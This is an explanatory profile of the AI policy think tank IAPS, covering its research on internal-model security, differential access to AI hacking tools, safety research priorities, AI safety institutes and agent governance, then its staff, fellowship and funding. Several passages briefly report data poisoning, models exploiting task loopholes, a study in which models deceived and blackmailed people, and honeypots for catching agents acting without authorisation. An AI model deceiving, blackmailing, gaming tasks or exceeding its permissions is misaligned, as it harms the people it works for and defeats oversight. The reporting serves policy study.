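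Acharya and Delaney's first concern in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* was theft. RAND grades the security of AI companies from SL1, which should stop hobbyists, to SL5, which should withstand the most capable states, and Google had described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with SL2. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers designed models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither incident involved the theft of model weights, so they are better evidence of carelessness than of successful espionage. Acharya and Delaney nevertheless judged that the industry's defences were probably too weak to stop sophisticated attackers.

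An internal model can also do harm while it stays inside the company. A saboteur might tamper with its training, and in one 2023 experiment as few as 100 poisoned examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. The model might also misbehave without any sabotage, as some models had by exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Either problem could spread if the company uses the model to help build its successor. Delaney and Acharya wanted companies to tell the government about their most capable internal models and their security plans. They also wanted the federal government to start testing models earlier in development and to give companies more help against foreign spies.

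*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single reporting standard to cover California's law, New York's law and the EU's code of practice. It uses the recent example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

### Giving defenders a head start

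Anthropic's next step with Mythos closely resembled an idea of Ee's. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which Ee wrote with Kraprayoon, O'Brien and others, is about "differential access", which means controlling who can use AI hacking tools so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers tended to decide who should have access to a capability by asking how criminals might misuse it. Ee and the co-authors wanted them to ask also which defenders could use it safely. If a developer withholds a capability from everyone, attackers may still steal it or find it in an open model a few months later, and defenders will have had no chance to prepare.

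They described three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

- Under "promote access", the developer releases a low-risk capability widely and helps important defenders to adopt it.
- Under "manage access", it checks who the users are, limits what each can do and monitors them.
- Under "deny by default", only a few carefully vetted users get in. At the extreme, these are the developer and the government.

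The choice also depends on the defender. A cybersecurity firm might get a risky tool that a small business would not, because the firm can handle it safely and protects thousands of clients.

One of the report's example schemes was a "rapid response force", a small trusted group that would use advanced models to find and fix flaws in important software. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to a small group of organisations for this purpose. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, noted that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which they had named as suitable members, were all partners. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is broader, with tiers for vetted companies and independent researchers, and is closer to another of the 2025 schemes, which would have given large numbers of well-meaning hackers monitored access to dual-use tools.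 The report described similar programmes before either company launched its own, though this does not prove that either took the idea from IAPS.

The companies have done much less to promote access. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt pointed out that Glasswing's launch partners included 12 major technology firms, while federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved. Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A hospital that cannot switch off its systems to install a patch gains little when someone finds flaws faster, and may even be worse off because attackers can use the same flaws.

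Ee and Kraprayoon said restricted access was like a quarantine, which gains time but does not cure anyone. They wanted a government programme based on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The programme would decide which defenders to help first, turn models into tools that a water company could use, and send engineers to install them.

Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did nearly as well as Mythos on cybersecurity tests. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open models are about eight months behind the frontier. If so, anyone could download a model as capable as the April version of Mythos by about December 2026. By June, Ee had left the institute's staff and was working as a consultant.

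### Which safety research gets done?

Delaney's first widely noticed work at IAPS, as a research assistant in 2024, was a survey of the safety research AI companies were already doing, meant to help governments and philanthropists avoid funding the same research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into one of 11 categories.

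| Category | What the researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge the output | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what the numbers inside a model represent | 19 |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
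| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Make models worse at dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of bad behaviour and test remedies on them | 1 |
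| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm from a model with the wrong goals | 0 |

The count misses unpublished work, so the authors also asked whether reputation, regulation or the prospect of more useful products would push companies to research each category. They concluded that multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design would probably progress slowly without outside money. The figures given here correct an earlier version, which left out relevant papers because of a coding error.

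The table is now out of date. In 2025 Google DeepMind endorsed AI control, an area where the review had found no papers. The same year Anthropic tested 16 leading models and reported that all of them would deceive people, and even blackmail them, when it served their goals. That research is close to model organisms work, so the forecast of slow progress in that area looks too pessimistic.

O'Brien approached the question from the other side and asked experts what researchers ought to study. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate parts of a list of 105 research areas, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They gave each area two scores from 1 to 5. "Importance" was whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. "Tractability" was whether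 an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the average scores gave a ranking out of 25:

1. Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow (21.25)
2. Testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22)
3. Testing for deception, scheming and similar behaviour (20.19)
4. Monitoring AI agents (19.70)
5. Testing hacking abilities (19.13)

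The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had chosen 4, its score would have been about 19.8 and it would have come third. Two areas in the published top 15 also scored below the survey's minimum of 4 for tractability. The score for the sixth-placed area, finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, is more reliable because it is based on 16 ratings.

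The broader patterns are more believable. Experts preferred practical testing to theory, and they ranked two multi-agent topics seventh and eighth, in a field where Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers. They also thought some security work was vital but too big for $10 million. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, which supports Delaney and Acharya's case for government help.

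### What became of the AI safety institutes?

In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced institutes to do some AI testing themselves rather than rely on companies for all of it. Within a year, seven jurisdictions had similar institutes. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest tried to identify what they had in common.

"Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes" counted only the British, American and Japanese institutes as the first wave. All three were technical government bodies with a specific mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. The paper excluded the EU's AI Office because it enforces a law, France's institute because it put more weight on innovation, and the bodies in Canada and Singapore because too little was known about them.

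Testing models was central to the work of the first-wave institutes, which also did research, worked on standards and brought governments and companies together. Their resources varied widely. Britain had committed about £100 million up to 2030 and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

Critics complained that the institutes were too narrow, duplicated the work of standards bodies and were too close to industry. The last complaint is hard to answer because an institute with no legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

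Both leading institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Araujo and colleagues had thought a second wave of institutes, perhaps starting in France, might pay more attention to innovation, but they did not foresee that the American institute would add "innovation" to its name.

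In August 2025 the American centre was still testing frontier models for national security risks before release, with the companies cooperating voluntarily. In 2026 Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt wanted it to do more, including helping CISA choose AI tools that find and fix flaws in government software.

### Governing AI agents

Kraprayoon and Williams wrote *AI Agent Governance* (2025), the institute's main introduction to agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal with little or no instruction about how to reach it. The paper describes what life might be like with millions of agents and maps the unsolved problems. At the time, only a few researchers were working on the subject, and agents struggled with tasks that would take a person more than an hour. By August 2025, GPT-5 could complete software tasks that would take a person about two hours roughly half the time. The OpenAI/Hugging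 Face incident followed in 2026.

Governments have been slower. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review from July, found only one dedicated governance framework for agents anywhere, which Singapore had released in January. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends four documents to organisations managing single agents. Only the guide by Kraprayoon and Williams dates from before 2026. The others are Singapore's framework, advice from Australia's cyber agency and its intelligence partners, and software security group OWASP's list of the top ten security risks.

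Kraprayoon, who was a senior researcher on the Frontier Security team in June 2026, has since focused on agents that carry out cyberattacks. The resulting reports cover how to detect such agents and how hospitals and utilities could use their own to test their defences. Another report suggests that companies plant honeypots in their systems. These decoys would reveal when an agent the company has let in takes unauthorised actions, though IAPS says the technique needs deeper technical research.

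## Where do the staff come from, and where do they go?

Aarne, Grunewald, Guest, O'Brien and Ee joined before IAPS had its name. In June 2023 they were on a team of 11 at Rethink Priorities. Ten of the 11 are known by name, and the other was probably Aird's co-lead. Six of the ten still held posts at IAPS in 2026, three had left, and it is unclear what happened to the tenth.

| Name | Role in June 2023 | Latest known position |
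|---|---|---|
| Michael Aird | Co-lead | Left in November 2023; now at Longview Philanthropy |
| Zoe Williams | Research manager, AI companies' safety practices | Managing Director (April 2026) |
| Shaun Ee | Researcher, AI companies' safety practices | Left by June 2026; consultant |
| Joe O'Brien | Research assistant, AI companies' safety practices | Researcher (June 2026) |
| Onni Aarne | Associate researcher, compute | Research lead (autumn 2026) |
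| Erich Grunewald | Research assistant, compute | Senior researcher (2026) |
| Oliver Guest | Associate researcher, China | Researcher; on the team page in April 2026 |
| Bill Anderson-Samways | Associate researcher, US regulation | Senior researcher, mostly working at RAND; on the team page in April 2026 |
| Ashwin Acharya | Researcher, US regulation | Left for a RAND fellowship, date unclear |
| Patrick Levermore | Research assistant, US regulation | Unknown |

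### Who stayed and who left

Everyone who worked on compute or China in 2023 is still at IAPS, most of them in more senior jobs. The three-person group on US regulation has broken up. That could be chance in such a small group, but it fits with the institute dropping "regulation" from its team names.

Ashwin Acharya had worked at Georgetown's CSET, where he co-wrote a study of the Chinese government's spending on AI research, and then at Oxford, according to CSET's *Ashwin Acharya*. He stayed long enough to work under the IAPS name, then became a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND, according to a directory entry, The Org's *Ashwin Acharya*. He may have left RAND too, since his author page, AI Frontiers' *Ashwin Acharya*, gives no current employer and lists RAND only among the organisations he has worked with.

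Anderson-Samways used to research climate policy at a Westminster think tank, according to the Social Market Foundation's *Our People*, and in 2023 he was studying how likely governments were to get involved in developing advanced AI. He is still a senior researcher on the Frontier Security team, but he spends most of his time as a contract researcher at RAND and is on part-time secondment to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to IAPS's undated *Bill Anderson-Samways*. Counting him among the six who stayed overstates how much of the 2023 team IAPS still has.

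Levermore was studying whether members of the public should get rewards for finding safety problems in AI systems. He may still be at IAPS, or may have left without an announcement.

Ee is the most senior researcher known to have left since Aird. He had coordinated cyber policy for the Singapore government and helped run a cybersecurity programme at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. Besides doing research at IAPS, he led the expansion of its outreach to American policymakers, according to Lawfare's *Shaun Ee*. He now works as a consultant on AI policy and cybersecurity.

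Aird, Acharya and Anderson-Samways all went to RAND, at least part-time. One likely reason is that RAND's fast-growing AI centre was hiring. People also move the other way. Karson Elmgren, who studies China on the International Strategy team, has worked at RAND, CSET and OpenAI, according to IAPS's *Karson Elmgren*.

Staff can take a fellowship elsewhere without leaving IAPS. O'Brien held one in AI safety entrepreneurship at the Federation of American Scientists, and its page *Joe O’Brien* still describes him as an IAPS researcher.

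People who joined after June 2023 are harder to follow. Delaney arrived as a research assistant after internships in the Australian government, at a trading firm in Hong Kong and in British research on screening orders for synthetic DNA, according to IAPS's *Oscar Delaney*. He was still at the institute in August 2025 and was lead author of its 2026 paper on reporting the risks of internal models, so there is no sign that he has left. Asher Brass, Aarne's co-author on location verification, came from a start-up that protects medical devices from hackers. A 2025 draft of the compute team's page on the IAPS website included him, but the 2026 version does not. He may have left, or IAPS may have chosen to feature other people.

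### Recruits from government

IAPS hired ten people in 2025, almost as many as were on the whole team in June 2023. Its recent recruits have much more experience in government than the early team had. On the early team, Ee had been an official, but Grunewald had been a programmer, Anderson-Samways a climate researcher and Williams a manager in the technology industry.

Three of the newer staff came more or less straight from government departments:

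- Diego Duchi was Head of AI Policy at the British Treasury, where he advised the Chancellor of the Exchequer. He is now Associate Director of the compute team and oversees its work, according to IAPS.
- Theo Bearman led work on AI regulation and readiness at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He also worked on the government's contingency plans for risks that AI makes worse, according to Just Security's *Theo Bearman*. He is now a researcher on the Frontier Security team.
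- Cassia King was a policy adviser at the US Commerce Department, in the bureau that runs export controls on chips. She is now a senior researcher on compute. Her publications, listed on IAPS's *Cassia King*, include a paper that calls her old bureau's conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China unenforceable.

Brianna Rosen, who runs the Frontier Security team, previously served on the National Security Council and worked in the Office of the Vice President, and later co-founded a programme on cyber and technology policy at Oxford, according to IAPS.

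Her deputy, Nick Yap, came from the Atlantic Council. He spent ten years there managing a laboratory that investigates online disinformation, and it grew from two staff to 50 in 17 countries, according to IAPS's *Nick Yap*. Kelsey Henquinet, who supports the institute's policy and outreach work, previously coordinated events and fellowships at the same laboratory, according to IAPS's *Kelsey Henquinet*.

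Matthew Mittelsteadt, now a senior researcher on the Frontier Security team, is perhaps the least expected recruit. He co-founded an AI project at the Mercatus Center and was a fellow at the Cato Institute, according to IAPS's *Matthew Mittelsteadt*. Both think tanks favour free markets and are generally wary of regulation.

IAPS has put some of these newcomers in charge of people who know the subject better. Aarne had been working on compute policy since 2022, but Duchi oversees the team. This suggests the institute thinks it has plenty of technical ideas and needs people who know how a ministry makes decisions.

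The institute has also hired people who used to work for technology companies or advise them. Elmgren worked at OpenAI, and El-Dakhakhni advised Uber. King and Cara Labrador, a senior researcher on Frontier Security, both worked at Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm. Labrador helped leading technology companies there deal with regulation and align their research with national security priorities, according to a careers page on the IAPS website. The institute's ban on corporate funding does not stop it from hiring people who have worked for companies, and it would struggle to find staff who understood the industry if it did.

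The same undated careers page advertises no vacancies. When IAPS isn't hiring, the obvious way in is its fellowship.

### The AI Policy Fellowship

The fellowship is a paid three-month programme for people who want to move into AI policy or get better at it. Renan Araujo, who runs it, was chief of staff to appeal judges in Brazil and then a research manager at Rethink Priorities, and led the International Strategy team before taking over the institute's programmes. Arushi Gupta, a former legislative fellow in the House of Representatives, helps lead the fellowship, according to IAPS's *Arushi Gupta*.

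The fellowship has grown quickly, from 12 fellows in its first class in 2024 to 29 in 2025 and 28 in 2026. IAPS chose the 2025 class from more than 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. The next class runs from 22 February to 14 May 2027 and could have as many as 45 fellows, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Senior fellows will receive $24,000 and other fellows $18,000, plus $3,000 for those based in Washington or London. The basic stipends for a full class would cost between $810,000 and $1.08 million.

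Fellows begin with two weeks together in Washington, where they meet officials and researchers. They then spend ten weeks on a project under a mentor, who may work at IAPS or at another organisation, such as RAND or the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society. On the research track, a fellow develops one question from a rough idea into a publishable paper. The applied track suits people who would rather organise a workshop, draft a policy memo or help assess grant applications. Three months is often too short, and more than half of the last class extended their stay by four to 12 weeks.

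Applicants do not need a technical background or policy experience. The 2026 class included a second-year undergraduate and Yvette Bourcicot, who had been one of the US Army's most senior civilian officials for personnel policy. At least seven of the ten senior fellows had served in a national government or its armed forces, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. They included a Marine Corps pilot, a British diplomat who had reported on national security trials in Hong Kong, and Ben Carroll, who works on national security policy at Britain's AI Security Institute.

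Two of the six experts on the compute team's page are former fellows. Dave Banerjee wrote a report on AI integrity during his fellowship and is now a researcher. Hamish Low had been an industry analyst covering telecoms and technology. Neither was in the 2024 or 2026 class, so both were probably in the 2025 class.

The 2024 class has the fullest record of what happened next, because IAPS published each fellow's plans soon after the programme ended:

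- Three joined The Future Society, in Berlin, Brussels and Paris. All three had done their fellowship projects with it.
- Five went to other research organisations or planned to. Christian Chung took a RAND fellowship alongside a doctorate, Vinay Hiremath joined the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, and Tao Burga became a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress. Romeo Dean was to join the AI Futures Project after finishing a master's degree, and Sumaya Nur Adan planned to continue as a research affiliate at Oxford.
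- Rida Fayyaz went to Microsoft to work on responsible AI.
- Christopher Covino and Ulysse Richard kept the jobs they already had, at the US cyber defence agency CISA and the UN's disarmament office.
- Jamie Bernardi was looking for a role in British AI policy.

The fellowship gave The Future Society three months, paid for by IAPS, to see what three of the fellows could do before they joined it. Some of the 12 placements on the list are part-time or unpaid, so it would be wrong to count them all as new jobs.

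### Moves into government

IAPS says that former fellows have taken full-time jobs in government, but it doesn't name the fellows or their departments. It does name seven employers, none of which is a government body: RAND, the Institute for Progress, The Future Society, the AI Futures Project, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Health Security and IAPS itself.

Among the staff, the clearest case of a move into government is Anderson-Samways's part-time secondment to the AI Security Institute, during which he keeps his post at IAPS. No member of staff is known to have left for a permanent government job. Some may have done so unnoticed, since civil servants don't usually publish biographies, but the staff known to have left went to RAND and into consultancy.

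Serving officials who come to IAPS may matter more. Covino was a contracted senior adviser at CISA when he became a fellow. During the fellowship he drafted recommendations for the Department of Homeland Security's AI safety board and for a bill called the Secure AI Act. He then planned to stay at CISA and advise IAPS part-time. If Carroll returns to full-time work at the AI Security Institute, he will take what he has learned with him. Neither would count as a placement, but both connect the institute to people who make decisions.

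### The criticism of shared funders

Some journalists see connections like these as a problem. They have written mainly about the links between effective altruism and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many think advanced AI could threaten humanity.

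When Chuck Schumer was Senate majority leader, he relied on three senators for help with AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, according to Feedbagel's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a summary of an article. Open Philanthropy funded fellows' salaries. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing system for AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that such advisers would draw attention away from bias, privacy and lost jobs, and that the big AI companies would benefit.

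The same few institutions keep appearing in these accounts. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both came from CSET, whose founder, Jason Matheny, went on to run RAND. RAND had considerable influence on the Biden administration's AI policy. If one group of donors pays both the people who write proposals and the people who advise senators on them, a senator may hear the same opinion from several sources and mistake it for a consensus.

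Neither article is about IAPS. Horizon's fellows work in lawmakers' offices, while most IAPS fellows work with researchers. But IAPS shares much of the same background. It grew out of Rethink Priorities, which has roots in effective altruism, and most of IAPS's known funding came on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Several of its people have spent time at CSET or RAND.

The institute says that "intellectual independence is one of our core values". According to IAPS's *Governance*, it refuses corporate money and any other funding that it believes might compromise that independence. IAPS did not write this general policy in response to these articles. The ban on corporate money addresses the fear that AI companies could buy favourable research, but not the complaint about philanthropic money. For that money, the only safeguard is the institute's own judgement of which donors might compromise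 its independence.

The undated IAPS governance page mentions only philanthropic organisations and individuals as donors, but an automated check by Longterm Wiki in March 2026 found allied governments listed too. IAPS may have changed the page.

The hiring record partly supports the critics. People move between IAPS, RAND and a handful of AI policy nonprofits, and Banerjee and Low had also both been fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Someone with such a career can easily end up with few colleagues who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous.

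Mittelsteadt's hiring is good evidence that IAPS does not hire only like-minded people. Duchi, King and Bearman, whose earlier employers were outside the network, are weaker evidence of the same. But a CV is a poor guide to someone's opinions. Hiring former officials makes the staff less uniform, but it also gives IAPS more of the access to government that worries the critics.

The fellowship's admissions process probably affects the range of views more. IAPS is open to people from almost any profession, but interest and fluency in its research topics are a key part of selection. A Marine pilot and a philosophy student who are both admitted probably already agree that frontier AI deserves urgent attention.
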